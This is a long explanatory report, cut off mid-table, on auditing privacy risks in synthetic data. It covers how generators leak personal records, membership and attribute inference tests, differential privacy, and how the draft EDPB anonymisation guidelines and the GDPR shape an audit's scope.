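# Auditing the privacy risks of synthetic data, from training to release

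## How synthetic data are made and how they can reveal personal data

Synthetic data are artificial records or texts that a computer procedure generates using data about real people. A hospital that wants outside researchers to study its treatments may publish artificial patient records that show the same patterns as the real ones, and keep the originals private. Government bodies in the United States, the United Kingdom and Israel have used the technique for census data, according to *Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation* (Ganev and De Cristofaro, 2026), and companies sell it to banks, insurers and health services.

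Synthetic data originated in official statistics. In 1993 Donald Rubin proposed fitting a model to confidential survey answers and releasing simulated respondents in place of the real ones. For the next two decades practitioners seldom measured the privacy risk because they considered the records "fake", as Snoke (2026) recounts in *How Should We Measure Empirical Risk when Synthesizing Population Data?* They became less confident that such records were safe about ten years ago, when developers began to use neural networks large enough to memorise their training records. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) lists the belief that synthetic data are inherently private as a "common and dangerous misconception". A privacy audit measures how much a release discloses about the people whose records were used to make it.

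### From real rows to new ones

A generator is the model or procedure that produces synthetic data. The example of an invented clinic with eight patients shows how one works.

| Patient | Age | District | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30s | North | Asthma |
| 2 | 30s | North | Diabetes |
| 3 | 30s | South | Asthma |
| 4 | 60s | North | Diabetes |
| 5 | 60s | South | Diabetes |
| 6 | 60s | South | Diabetes |
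| 7 | 60s | South | Asthma |
| 8 | 20s | West | Wilson disease |

One simple type of generator, the Bayesian network, learns which columns depend on which and then draws new rows from what it has learned, as *A Comparative Study of Open-Source Libraries for Synthetic Tabular Data Generation* (2025) explains. Suppose district and diagnosis each depend on age. Three of the eight patients are in their thirties. Of those three, two live in North and one in South, while two have asthma and one has diabetes. To write a new row, the generator draws an age group at the observed rates, then a district at the rates for that age group, then a diagnosis in the same way. About one row in 24 will describe a person in their thirties from South with diabetes, even though the clinic has no such patient.

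Commercial generators handle far more columns and use other methods. *LLM-as-a-Discriminator* (2026) surveys the main families: copulas, which are formulas for how columns vary together; decision trees; generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces rows and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones; diffusion models, which are trained to turn random noise into records; and language models. A language model treats each row as a line of text. It is given example rows in its prompt or is trained further on the table, as *When Tables Leak* (2025) explains.

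Most of these methods sample from a learned distribution, so a synthetic record need not correspond to a particular person. Others make one synthetic record from each real record, and *Privacy Measurement in Tabular Synthetic Data* (Boudewijn, Ferraris and colleagues, 2023) identifies this as the riskier design.

### Artificial text

One way to produce synthetic text is to fine-tune an existing language model, which means continuing its training on the private texts. In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model to write film reviews after a prompt stating whether the review was positive or negative. They then gave the model the same prompts and collected the new reviews it wrote.

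Prompting leaves the model unchanged and puts the private text into the request. In *InvisibleInk* (2025), for example, the prompt contains a real hospital discharge summary and an instruction to write another one about a fake patient. A prompt can also describe only the format of the records and contain no private text. The output from such a prompt is adequate for testing software, but Amin, Das and colleagues (2026) point out in *Phantoms and Disclosures* that it is less useful to a researcher who wants to know how treatments relate to outcomes.

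Rewriting processes the private texts one at a time. How much it protects depends heavily on the instruction, as Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2026) show with a made-up patient record in *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data*. When a language model was told to paraphrase the record and preserve every medical fact, it wrote new sentences but kept the patient's name, date of birth, street address and drugs. It changed the name, birth date, address and unusual drug, but kept the common diagnoses, when told to replace anything rare or distinctive with a plausible invention.

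### The stages from preparation to later use

Generation is one step in a longer process, and decisions at every step affect what leaks. In the first step, preparation, the data holder chooses which people and columns to include, deletes names and account numbers, and merges duplicate entries, because models memorize repeated records more strongly. The holder also sets aside some real records from the same source. These held-out data are not used in training, but many tests require them. Official guidance also starts before any model exists. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore* summarizes five steps from Singapore's data protection commission, the first of which is to know and prepare the source data. Digital Health CRC's *SynD Synthetic Health Data Governance Framework* begins with an assessment of the use case.

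Training adjusts the generator's parameters until its output resembles the real data. Developers often train several versions, compare each with the real records and keep the best. For an auditor, this selection is a separate stage from training because each comparison uses the personal data again.

Developers then draw records from the chosen generator and discard those that are impossible or that copy a real person. Checking for copies requires access to the real records, as does computing the privacy scores that vendors show clients. Ganev and De Cristofaro note that every new synthetic dataset requires new computations on the sensitive data.

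The holder may release the synthetic dataset, the generator, or another model trained on the synthetic data. According to *SoK* (2025), a survey of synthetic images, this choice determines which attacks are possible. Between about 2018 and 2022, firms commonly produced a single dataset and discarded the generator. Many now let customers query the generator for as much data as they like.

Later use begins when recipients merge the data with other sources or train their own models on them. Traces of the original people can remain even at this stage. Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung (2026), in *Position*, cite experiments in which fine-tuning a language model on generated text made personal details easier to extract from the model.

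### What an attacker can learn

Membership inference means using a release to work out whether a given person's data were used to build the generator. People whose data were used are called members, and comparable people whose data were not used are called non-members. The harm depends on the subject of the dataset. Snoke gives the example of a survey of HIV-positive people, where anyone who discovers that a neighbour took part also learns the neighbour's HIV status. Discovering that someone is in a national census reveals nothing, because everyone is supposed to be in it.

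In attribute inference, an attacker who knows some facts about a person uses the released data to work out another. An employer who knows an employee's age, postcode and job could find the synthetic records closest on those details and read off the diagnosis that most of them share. *Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics* (Steier, Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2025) describes this nearest-neighbour method as the most common form of the attack.

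A guess can be correct without any leak, though. If most people in their sixties in a district have diabetes, the guess will usually be right too for residents who never visited the clinic, and synthetic data are meant to convey such patterns. Testers therefore run the same inference on people whose records were not used to make the synthetic data, and count only success above that baseline as leakage.

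Reconstruction recovers whole records. The attacker may not need to choose a target first, since repeated sampling can produce rows or passages that the generator has memorised. A stranger could read a psychiatric patient's complete discharge summary. Ganev and De Cristofaro consider it a serious breach if an attacker confidently recovers even a handful of records. Testers still rely most on membership inference, partly because, as Meeus and colleagues observe, protection against it implies protection against attribute inference and reconstruction.

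### Why a row that matches nobody can still give someone away

The synthetic patient in their thirties from South with diabetes matches nobody at the clinic, but the generator could produce that row only because the table included patient 3, the only person in their thirties from South. Without that record, the rate for South in the age group would be zero. Anyone who sees the row and knows the method learns that someone in their thirties from South attended the clinic.

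A generator's output probabilities carry information about its training records, even in large generators, where the effect is harder to see. Each training record makes similar outputs slightly more likely. This effect is stronger when a generator overfits, meaning it reproduces the peculiarities of its training records along with the general patterns. In *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data*, Pilgram, Dankar and colleagues (2025) identify overfitting as the way synthetic records can come arbitrarily close to real ones.

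An exact match may also be a coincidence. A generator that has learned the local area code will eventually produce real people's telephone numbers, including some that were not in its training data. Amin and colleagues call such cases phantom disclosures, and in one financial dataset they attribute 271 of 763 apparent leaks of identifying details to them. They estimate the rate by counting matches with held-out data, which serve as the control group.

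Rare records, such as patient 8's, are the most exposed. Every synthetic row for a person in their twenties is an exact copy of patient 8, and a release of eight rows has a 66 per cent chance of containing at least one. If patient 8 is removed from the table, that chance drops to zero. Patient 5 shares every value with patient 6. If patient 5 is removed, the chance that a given row shows a person in their sixties from South with diabetes falls from 28 to 19 per cent, a change that is much harder to detect. *Risk-Equalized Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (Asiaee, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a realistic equivalent of patient 8, someone with a rare genetic condition who is also unusually young and comes from a small region.

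However, rarity is an imperfect guide to individual risk. *Subgroup Membership Inference Audits of Differentially Private Synthetic Text* (Sun, Schlegel and colleagues, 2026) found that when the generator had formal privacy protection, unusual texts were, as a group, easier to detect than random ones. About 40 per cent of the remaining leakage fell on a tenth of the records. But no attribute of the records predicted which ones, and the exposed records changed from one generator to another, so a data holder cannot find everyone at risk just by looking for unusual records in the real data.

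### Access levels and the tools of a test

An attacker's access level describes what the attacker can see. With what researchers call "no-box" access, the attacker has only the synthetic data and can check how closely they resemble the target's record. "Black-box" access also lets the attacker query the generator to request more data or, in some systems, to ask how probable a given text is. "White-box" access also reveals the generator's internal parameters. In tests by Meeus and colleagues, a planted text had to occur eight times as often to be as detectable from the synthetic data alone as from the probabilities that the model assigned to it. At any level, the attacker may also have background knowledge, such as part of the target's record or a similar dataset.

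To infer whether a particular record was used to train a generator, a tester can train shadow models, which are copies of the generator trained either with or without that record. The tester notes how the outputs of the two groups differ and then judges which group the real generator resembles. The method is powerful but takes a lot of computation, since each shadow model must be trained separately.

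A canary is an artificial record that the tester plants in the training data to see whether traces of it leak. Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues created 100 fictional patients, gave each an invented drug such as "Mabsartinib", and planted each record between one and 64 times. Because the drug's name exists nowhere else, a model that becomes more likely to predict it after the patient's other details must have learned it from the planted record.

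A membership attack usually gives each person a score, with higher scores for people who seem more likely to be members. The AUC, short for "area under the curve", is the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect attack gives 1.

Because the AUC is an average, it can hide severe exposure of a few people. Suppose an attack on 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members identifies 100 of the members with certainty and does no better than chance on everyone else. Its AUC is 0.55, only slightly above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Yet at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, where it wrongly labels ten non-members as members, the attack finds about 109 members, while guessing would find ten. Auditors therefore also report the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, which is the share of members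 an attack finds when it mislabels very few non-members.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the probabilities of a procedure's outputs. Let M be the procedure, D and D′ two datasets that are identical except for one person's data, and S any set of possible outputs. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every S,

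Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

If δ (delta) is zero, the formula means that no result is more than e^ε times as likely with a person's data as without. D and D′ can change places, so the limit applies in both directions. An ε (epsilon) of 0.1 allows a factor of about 1.1, an ε of 1 a factor of 2.7, and an ε of 8 a factor of almost 3,000. An attacker who starts with even odds that someone is a member can reach at most 73 per cent confidence when ε is 1. When ε is 8, the limit rises to 99.97 per cent, which leaves almost no guaranteed protection, although realistic attacks often fall well short of that limit.

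Delta is a small allowance for cases that break the e^ε limit. The clinic's generator would need a large one. A copy of patient 8 appears in 66 per cent of eight-row releases when patient 8 is in the table and in none otherwise, so no value of ε can satisfy the formula unless δ is at least 0.66. By comparison, Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues set δ at 0.00001 in their experiments. Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung warn that the failures even a small δ permits can affect the rare records that most need protection. Epsilon is also a worst-case limit. Asiaee and colleagues note that typical records may lose far less privacy than ε allows, while outliers come close to the limit.

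Developers usually meet the definition by adding random noise during training. The standard method for neural networks, DP-SGD, limits how much any single record can change the model at each training step, then adds noise to that step. The guarantee covers everything the finished generator produces, so generating more data causes no further privacy loss. Retraining on the real records does cause further loss, as does applying any filter that uses them. As Boudewijn and colleagues stress, the guarantee is a property of the generator and not of the data it produces, so nobody can confirm it by inspecting the synthetic records.

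## What the law asks an audit to show

A data holder who describes synthetic data as anonymous is making a legal claim. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, meaning information that relates to an identified or identifiable person, but not anonymous data. Under the GDPR, a hospital needs no legal basis to publish anonymous data, sell them, keep them indefinitely or put them to a new use, and its former patients have no right to see or erase them. If the patients were in fact identifiable, the hospital owed them the GDPR's protections from the day of the release.

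The claim covers only the synthetic records. Making them from real records is itself a use of personal data, so the hospital needs a legal basis for that step, must tell patients about it and should document how it made and tested the data. The original records remain personal data for as long as the hospital can identify the people in them.

The main official guidance on testing whether data is anonymous is a draft, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities that enforce the GDPR. The EDPB adopted the draft on 7 July 2026, took comments until 30 October and had published no final version by early December. Such drafts usually keep much of their text after consultation, according to the law firm Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation*. The draft updates a 2014 opinion in which the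 EDPB's predecessor, the Article 29 Working Party, named three risks: singling a person out, linking records and drawing inferences. Data holders who have already found a dataset anonymous under the 2014 opinion need not repeat the assessment, though the EDPB recommends checking again from time to time.

An assessor has to determine whether the information relates to a person and whether that person is identified or identifiable. If the answer to either question is no, the data are anonymous. The EDPB defines identifying someone as distinguishing them from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently, which does not require knowing their name. For data about people to be anonymous, the chance of identification must be insignificant in practice, though not necessarily zero, given the means that somebody is reasonably likely to use. Cost, time, technology and access to other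 information all affect which means are likely. The draft does not set a percentage below which the chance counts as insignificant.

The EDPB does not let a data holder answer no to the first question merely because a synthetic patient is not a particular person. Even statistics about groups can relate to individuals if someone could use a known technique to extract facts about them. Paragraph 82 applies the same reasoning to synthetic data and AI models because they represent correlations in the original data, so someone who queries them with known facts about a person may learn new facts about that person. *Anonymisation After SRB*, a commentary on the draft, argues that neither being synthetic nor coming from a generator trained on personal data is enough to settle whether data are anonymous or personal.

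### The three criteria

The EDPB has turned the three risks from 2014 into criteria that a dataset can pass or fail.

A dataset passes No Record Isolation if it contains no unique combination of values that relates to a single individual. Datasets with many columns are more likely to fail. The clinic's real table from the previous section fails because patient 8 is the only person in their twenties. Synthetic tables are harder to judge because a row that occurs only once may not match anyone. An auditor needs the real records to find out which of these rows match a real person.

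No Linkage concerns whether someone can match a record to another record about the same person in a different dataset. Sidley notes that a probable match also counts. The EDPB expects opinion survey answers to pass if they include no demographic details and nobody has recorded the same information elsewhere. Errors in synthetic records make matching harder, but the EDPB warns that it is difficult to tell whether they are large enough to prevent linkage, because noisy data can leak information in unexpected ways.

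The No Inference criterion matters most for synthetic data. A dataset fails it if someone can draw a specific and meaningful inference from the data. A specific inference concerns one identified or identifiable person. To be meaningful, it must be liable to affect that person's rights and interests, must rely on the data under test, and must not be available from general knowledge or from data about the population at large. In one of the EDPB's examples, a bank learns from old loan records that people with certain attributes tend to default, and concludes that a new applicant is a high risk. That conclusion is personal data about the applicant, but it does not make the old loan records personal data, because the applicant was never in them.

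If a dataset passes all three criteria, the holder can treat it as anonymous. A dataset that fails may still be anonymous, and *Anonymisation After SRB* describes the criteria as "warning lights, not a guillotine". After a failure, the assessor must check whether the isolated record, the link or the inference actually lets someone distinguish a person and treat that person differently. For a linked record, this means joining the two datasets and testing the combined information against the three criteria again.

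### With and without one person's record

Paragraph 71 of the draft sets out the test most relevant to an audit. Suppose an attacker uses synthetic data to infer that John Smith has diabetes. The assessor must find out whether that inference depended on his own data, ideally by tracing how the attacker reached it. If the process is too opaque to trace, the EDPB suggests generating the synthetic data twice, once from the original dataset and once from a copy without his data, and attempting the same inference on each version. If the inference works only on the version made with his data, it depends on his data, and the synthetic data relate to him. If the holder has already deleted the original data, it can try to show that the inference follows from general knowledge or from facts about the population.

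A footnote expresses the comparison in symbols. Let D be the original dataset, D′ the same dataset without any of John Smith's data, and A the procedure that produces the release. The assessor tries to predict some property S of John Smith, first from A(D) and then from A(D′). A prediction that works in the same way from both must come from facts about other people, because D′ contains nothing about him. If he appears in several rows of a table, the assessor has to remove all of them.

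The clinic illustrates both outcomes. An attacker who knows that patient 8 is in their twenties looks up synthetic patients of that age. With patient 8 in the table, all of them have Wilson disease. Without patient 8, the generator produces nobody in their twenties and the attacker learns nothing, so the inference relied on patient 8's record. For patient 5, who is in their sixties, the attacker would guess diabetes either way, because 75 per cent of the synthetic patients of that age have diabetes with patient 5 in the table and 67 per cent have it without.

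Patient 5's record still moved the figure by eight percentage points. The EDPB addresses such cases in another footnote, where it looks for a significant difference in what the attacker believes, one "on which an action could turn". It doesn't specify how large that difference must be, so an auditor has to decide what size of shift matters for the people in the data and explain why.

Membership and attribute tests make the same comparison. A membership test with shadow models can work only if A(D) and A(D′) differ. In an attribute test, S is the unknown fact, such as the diagnosis, and the test counts only success that depends on the person's own record. Both tests therefore give direct evidence of whether a release passes No Inference. Differential privacy limits the difference between A(D) and A(D′) in advance.

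The comparison needs more than the two versions described in paragraph 71 because most generators are random. Even with patient 8 in the table, about a third of eight-row releases contain no copy of that record. A single pair of releases could look alike by luck, so the tester has to repeat the process many times. This is impractical for everyone in a large dataset, so testers often use the non-member baseline instead. They then compare different people under one generator, rather than the same person under two versions as in the EDPB's footnote. The baseline is a fair substitute only if the held-out people resemble the members, and it measures leakage across a group without showing whose record caused it.

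Learning that someone was in the original data can itself reveal something about them. In the example with paragraph 79, an attacker works out from a supposedly anonymous dataset that Alex was in the original data. Those data covered members of a rowing club, so Alex must be a member. The EDPB adds that membership inference may be the first step towards other inferences.

### One exposed person can be enough

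Under paragraph 36, a dataset is anonymous only if the chance of identification is insignificant for every individual in it. The level of protection may vary between people as long as everyone meets that threshold. If some do not, the holder must treat the entire dataset as personal data unless it handles the exposed records separately.

Sidley puts this more gently, advising that a few personal records do not automatically make the whole dataset personal. This advice helps only a holder who can find those records and separate them. That may be impossible with synthetic data, because Sun and colleagues found no attribute that predicted which records were exposed.

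Under paragraph 87, a technique can count as successful even if it works against just one person in a large dataset. The result only has to be accurate enough, and the attacker confident enough, to distinguish that person and treat them differently.

Example 20 limits this rule. In it, an attacker uses a dataset about a large organisation's employees to infer their salaries. The method gets only one employee's salary right, and the attacker can only guess which one. The EDPB concludes that the dataset does not fail No Inference, because the attacker cannot act on the correct salary without knowing which one it is.

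Paragraph 87 and Example 20 together determine which results an auditor should report. An average over all the people in a dataset cannot show whether the dataset meets the standard. The example attack in the previous section had an AUC of only 0.55, but it identified 100 members with certainty, and each of those identifications is a success of the kind that paragraph 87 describes. A count of correct guesses can overstate the risk, since an attacker who guesses at random will be right about some people without knowing which. The true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate matches the legal standard more closely.

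### Anonymous for whom

The same data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another. The Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed this in *EDPS v SRB*. The case was between the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees how EU institutions use personal data, and the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks. The SRB had to tell people which recipients would get their data, but it argued that this duty did not cover a recipient who could not identify anyone.

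The court rejected that argument. The duty applied when the SRB collected the data, and the SRB could identify the people concerned at that point, so it did not matter whether the recipient could identify them later. On identifiability in general, however, the court considered the means that a particular party is reasonably likely to use. A hospital's data can therefore be anonymous for an independent research institute but still personal for the hospital.

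The EDPB adds two limits. First, a contractor that processes data on a hospital's behalf must assess identifiability from the hospital's perspective, so a company that produces synthetic data for clients cannot call their records anonymous just because its own staff cannot identify anyone. Second, if a recipient is reasonably likely to pass the data to someone who may be able to identify people, the data are personal for that transfer, and indirectly for the recipient as well.

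An anonymity claim is therefore incomplete unless it specifies for whom the data are meant to be anonymous. The EDPB offers two ways to test such a claim. Under the contextual approach, the assessor examines what each relevant party can realistically do, as the legal standard requires. An assessor who overlooks someone's abilities may wrongly declare the data anonymous. Under the simplified approach, the assessor ignores differences between parties and assumes that if a technique exists, somebody can use it. This is easier and more cautious, but may lead a holder to treat anonymous data as personal.

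In one of the EDPB's examples, a company publishes the total salary of its engineers, €550,000. According to an internal report, there are six engineers, and five of them form a team that costs €480,000. Anyone with both documents can work out that the sixth engineer earns €70,000. The published figure fails No Inference under the simplified approach, but under the contextual approach it fails only for people who can obtain the internal report.

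An assessor can start with the simplified approach and turn to the contextual one if a possible attack emerges. The simplified approach is not a separate legal standard. A holder can use it to show that data are anonymous, but a third party, such as an outside auditor, cannot use it to prove that the data are personal. An auditor who demonstrates an attack on a synthetic dataset must also show that a relevant party could realistically carry it out.

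A contextual defence can depend on assumptions that a membership test could disprove. In another of the EDPB's examples, a research institute keeps a table of patients' diagnoses by sex, year of birth and shortened postcode. Someone who knows those three details about a patient, and knows that the patient is in the table, can link the patient to their record. The institute reasons that no relevant party knows who is in the table and that nobody can find out from the table itself. If it replaced the table with synthetic data, a successful membership attack would undermine the second assumption.

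### Whether anyone would try

The EDPB cautions against relying on a lack of motivation to attack the data, because motives are difficult to prove and can change. People also identify others by accident, through negligence, or because outside circumstances force them to. The assessor may still consider how far the value of the identified data would make up for an attacker's cost and effort.

Ganev and De Cristofaro describe the "motivated intruder" test used by the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). The assessor asks whether a competent person with suitable resources, who wants to identify people in the data, would succeed. With synthetic data, this intruder could combine the generator's output with public records and freely available attack software.

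Neither regulator lets the data holder assume that nobody would want to identify people in the data. The ICO assumes a deliberate attempt, while the EDPB also considers accidental identification. An audit for both jurisdictions could use the ICO's motivated intruder test to choose its attacks, then check separately whether an ordinary user might recognise someone by chance.

The EDPB's long list of people who may be relevant to an assessment includes rogue employees, neighbours, journalists, intelligence agencies and criminals, though not all of them matter in every case. *Anonymisation After SRB* criticises the list as "adversarial sprawl" and argues for a rule on how much evidence is needed to include each kind of attacker. Without such a rule, a contextual assessment can turn into a search for the worst imaginable case.

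The same commentary objects to how little weight the EDPB gives to contracts. The EDPB does not treat a contract that forbids re-identification as a prohibition by law, and accepts it only as a supplement to technical measures. The commentary responds that research environments depend on several safeguards, including access controls, activity logs, accreditation and contractual penalties, and that the law should recognise their combined effect. For an auditor, the disagreement matters most when synthetic data have measurable leakage but only accredited researchers can see them. Under the draft, the auditor would have to show that the controls prevent those researchers from carrying out an attack, because a contract forbidding it would not be enough.

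### Matching attacks to legal risks

Ganev and De Cristofaro report that the EDPB's earlier Opinion 28/2024 on AI models calls for assessments to consider direct access to the model and current attacks, including membership inference, attribute inference and reconstruction. This guidance applies to synthetic data whenever the holder releases the generator or lets others query it. The opinion does not specify how much access or background knowledge a tester should assume, and it does not match the attacks to the three legal risks.

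Ganev and De Cristofaro propose matching each risk to an attack on a generator, based on the 2014 opinion and the ICO's guidance. They treat a successful attack as evidence that the holder has not reduced the risk enough. Their scheme differs from the EDPB's draft.

| Legal risk | Attack chosen by Ganev and De Cristofaro | Corresponding check in the EDPB draft |
|---|---|---|
| Singling out | Differencing: compare the generator's behaviour with and without a person's record | Look for unique combinations of values that relate to one person |
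| Linkability | Membership inference | Try to match records to another dataset |
| Inference | Attribute inference | Look for specific and meaningful inferences, including membership |

They put membership inference under linkability because a successful attack links a person's record to the training data. They acknowledge that membership inference does not cover every form of linkage, such as matching synthetic records to an outside database. The EDPB's No Linkage criterion is about that kind of matching. So an audit that reports low linkability risk because its membership attack failed has not tested No Linkage as the EDPB defines it.

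The classification also affects how to interpret a successful attack. Under No Inference, membership counts only if it is meaningful. Of Snoke's two examples, taking part in the HIV survey would count, but appearing in a national census would not. If an auditor classifies the attack as linkability, the mapping does not exclude the census case. An audit report can avoid this confusion by naming each attack and stating what the attacker learned about the person before assigning the result to a legal criterion.

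Reconstruction is relevant to all three risks, since an attacker who recovers a whole record learns everything in it. Ganev and De Cristofaro warn that resistance to differencing is not enough to show protection against singling out, because a synthetic record with a rare combination of values could still point to someone. Their scheme has no universal pass mark for any of the attacks. They think the acceptable level of attack success depends on context, so the auditor still has to make the same judgement that the EDPB's draft requires.

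### The proposed change to the definition

The definition of personal data is under negotiation. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. One amendment would have established that data are not necessarily personal even if they could be used to identify someone, as White explains in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The EDPB and the EDPS opposed it in a joint opinion. They argued that a definition should state what personal data are, not what they are not, according to IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*. They also objected to letting the Commission decide later which data cease to be personal after pseudonymisation, the replacement of names and other identifiers with codes.

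The member states sided with the regulators in the negotiating position they agreed on 21 October 2026, the date of the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports that the position keeps the existing definition and adds an amendment on pseudonymisation. During the negotiations, a Council working paper proposed a new Article 29a that would move the test of "means reasonably likely to be used" from the GDPR's introductory recitals into its binding articles and require the EDPB to issue an opinion on how to apply pseudonymisation and anonymisation.

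The Council, the European Parliament and the Commission cannot begin negotiating until Parliament has agreed its own position. In December 2026, *Digital Omnibus*, from the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reported that Parliament had paused its talks because of disagreements within its largest group, the European People's Party. For now, auditors must apply the definition already in the GDPR.

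## Setting the scope: what is released, who might attack it and who is at risk

Whether data count as anonymous depends on what an attacker could realistically do with them, so an auditor has to define the attacker before running any attack. The auditor also has to establish exactly what the data holder is releasing, whether the aim is to protect rows or people, and which records to test. An auditor who makes these decisions after seeing the results can dismiss any successful attack as unrealistic.

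### What leaves the organisation

If a hospital publishes one synthetic table, every recipient sees the same rows and the auditor can test them. The result does not extend to the generator that produced the table. An auditor might find no copy of patient 8 in one eight-row release from the clinic in the first section, but a customer who drew five such tables from the same generator would have a 99.5 per cent chance of getting at least one copy. Many products also let customers ask for particular kinds of record, for example to rebalance skewed data. A customer who asked the clinic's generator for patients in their twenties would get patient 8 every time.

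Ganev and De Cristofaro therefore argue that an assessment should cover the generator, and so the datasets it could produce. The auditor has to use the generator as a customer could, drawing many datasets of different sizes and requesting records from rare groups.

Unlimited access helps some attacks more than others. Guépin, Meeus and colleagues (2023), in *Synthetic is all you need*, varied the number of synthetic records available to a membership attack from 5,000 to 100,000 and found no significant change in its accuracy. Unlimited access is more useful for reconstruction, because each draw gives the attacker another chance to see a memorised record.

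Quality and privacy scores can also leak information about the training data. According to Ganev and De Cristofaro, half of the leading vendors rely entirely on similarity scores to demonstrate privacy to clients, and they give out exact values computed from the real records. An attacker who can query both the generator and its scores can infer membership or attributes with only a few requests. For example, if clients can have any table scored for exact matches with the training data, one of them could submit a table containing a single guessed record. A score of 100 per cent would confirm that the record is in the training data. If clients will see such scores, the auditor has to treat them as part of the release.

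### What the attacker knows

In *Synth-MIA*, Ward, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe an insurer that downloads a hospital's synthetic cancer dataset and tests whether a new applicant's record was in the original data. The insurer may have similar records in its own files, but it doesn't know which algorithm the hospital used to generate the data. The researchers think audits should concentrate on attackers like this. They argue that a data holder can keep the algorithm secret to block attacks that rely on knowing it, and that those attacks take a lot of computation because they require many shadow models.

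The point about cost is stronger than the point about secrecy. The EDPB's list of potentially relevant people includes rogue employees, who may well know the algorithm, and researchers often need to know how synthetic data were made before they can trust the data. An auditor who assumes that the algorithm will stay secret should explain who will keep it secret and for how long.

Shadow models usually require real records similar to the private ones, which outsiders may not have. Guépin and colleagues designed an attack that works without them. The attacker trains a new generator on the published synthetic data, uses its output to build shadow datasets, and adds the target's record to half of them. In tests on two census datasets and two generators, the attack judged membership correctly 62.8 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Accuracy rose to 65.5 per cent when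 the attacker could also query the original generator, and to about 77 per cent when the attacker had similar real data instead.

This attacker still knew more than the synthetic data, including the target's full record and the algorithm. The researchers had also chosen targets they expected to be vulnerable, so 62.8 per cent is not the risk to an average person. It is not an upper limit either, because if the target was in the original data, the synthetic data contain traces of that record, which carry over into the shadow datasets that are supposed to exclude it. When the researchers artificially removed this flaw, accuracy reached 85.8 per cent.

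The definition of differential privacy allows for a much stronger attacker, who knows every training record except the target's. In *Lost in the Averages*, Guépin, Krco and colleagues (2024) tested a version of this attacker and found that the mean AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.79. Hardly anyone outside the organisation would know so much, so success by this attacker does not show that a recipient could identify anyone, but failure is more reassuring than the failure of a weak attack. It therefore makes sense to specify at least two attackers, one with the means of the best-informed realistic recipient and one with more.

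The scope statement should list what each attacker has, because researchers use the same label for different attackers. Ward and colleagues note that "black-box" can mean an attacker who doesn't know the generator or one who does. The list should include which columns of the target's record the attacker knows. Membership tests usually assume that the attacker knows the full record, which may be realistic for an insurer but not for a neighbour.

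### A row or a person

Most tests treat each row as a different person. In a hospital database, one patient may have a row in the patient table, a dozen in a table of visits and fifty in a table of laboratory results. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Tabular Synthetic Data Under Conservative Threat Models* (Ward, 2026) shows that attacks on a single table can miss leaks from such data.

Ward begins with an invented shop database in which customers in the generator's training data have 100 transactions each and non-members have one. All other values are random. Attacks on the customer table do no better than guessing, but anyone who counts the transactions can identify every member.

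Ward then tested three generators on real linked tables, training each on 1,000 people or households and holding out the same number. The new attack uses a neural network, trained only on the synthetic data, to summarise all of a target's linked rows as a list of numbers, then measures how close that summary is to the nearest synthetic one. One dataset linked Californian households to the people living in them. When RelDiff generated the synthetic version, the best single-table attack found almost no training households without also wrongly flagging some non-members. The new attack found 15 per cent of them, about 150 households, with no false positives.

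An auditor who looked only at the AUC would have missed this, because the single-table attack scored slightly higher, at 0.67 against 0.64. The linked attack also has little information to exploit if a generator reproduces the links between tables badly. It gained almost nothing against RealTabFormer, whose synthetic data were the least faithful of the three.

A table that seems safe when attacked alone can still contain rows from people who are exposed when their linked rows are attacked together. In synthetic airline data generated by ClavaDDPM, an attack on the customer activity table had an AUC of 0.51, close to guessing. When Ward attacked each customer's linked rows together, the attack identified on average 12 per cent of members (customers in the training data) without wrongly identifying any non-members, although the figure varied widely between runs. Identifying a customer as a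 member also reveals that all of that customer's rows were in the training data.

If the unit of protection is a person, all of that person's rows must stay together, in either the training data or the held-out data. Otherwise the same patient could be both a member and a non-member. A differential privacy guarantee also depends on the unit. An epsilon calculated for single rows limits the influence of one visit, so it gives weaker protection to a patient with twelve visits. Some rows, such as a doctor's entry linked to hundreds of patients, don't belong to any one patient. Ward leaves open how to treat them, so the auditor has to state a rule.

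### Which records to test

Testing everyone with shadow models is rarely affordable. Meeus, Guépin and colleagues (2023), in *Achilles' Heels*, needed between 1.5 and 6 hours of computing per record, or up to 250 days for a table of only 1,000 records. Earlier researchers had tested a handful of records, some random and some chosen because they looked unusual. Meeus and colleagues proposed a rule for choosing them, based on how far each record lies from its five nearest neighbours in the real data:

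V(x) = [d(x, n₁) + d(x, n₂) + … + d(x, n₅)] / 5

Here x is the record, n₁ to n₅ are its nearest neighbours, and d is a distance from 0 for identical records to 1 for records with nothing in common. The distance combines the similarity of the categorical columns with that of the numerical columns, weighted by the number of each. The auditor tests the records with the highest V.

All three columns in the clinic's table contain categories, so the distance between two patients is the share of columns in which they differ. Patient 8 shares no values with any other patient and so scores 1. Patient 5's five nearest neighbours differ from Patient 5 in 0, 1, 1, 2 and 2 of the three columns, which gives a score of 0.4.

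The researchers used this rule and three alternatives to choose ten records each from two census datasets. They then attacked two generators, Synthpop (which uses decision trees) and BayNet (a Bayesian network). The table gives the mean AUC.

| How the records were chosen | UK census, Synthpop | UK census, BayNet | US census, Synthpop | US census, BayNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
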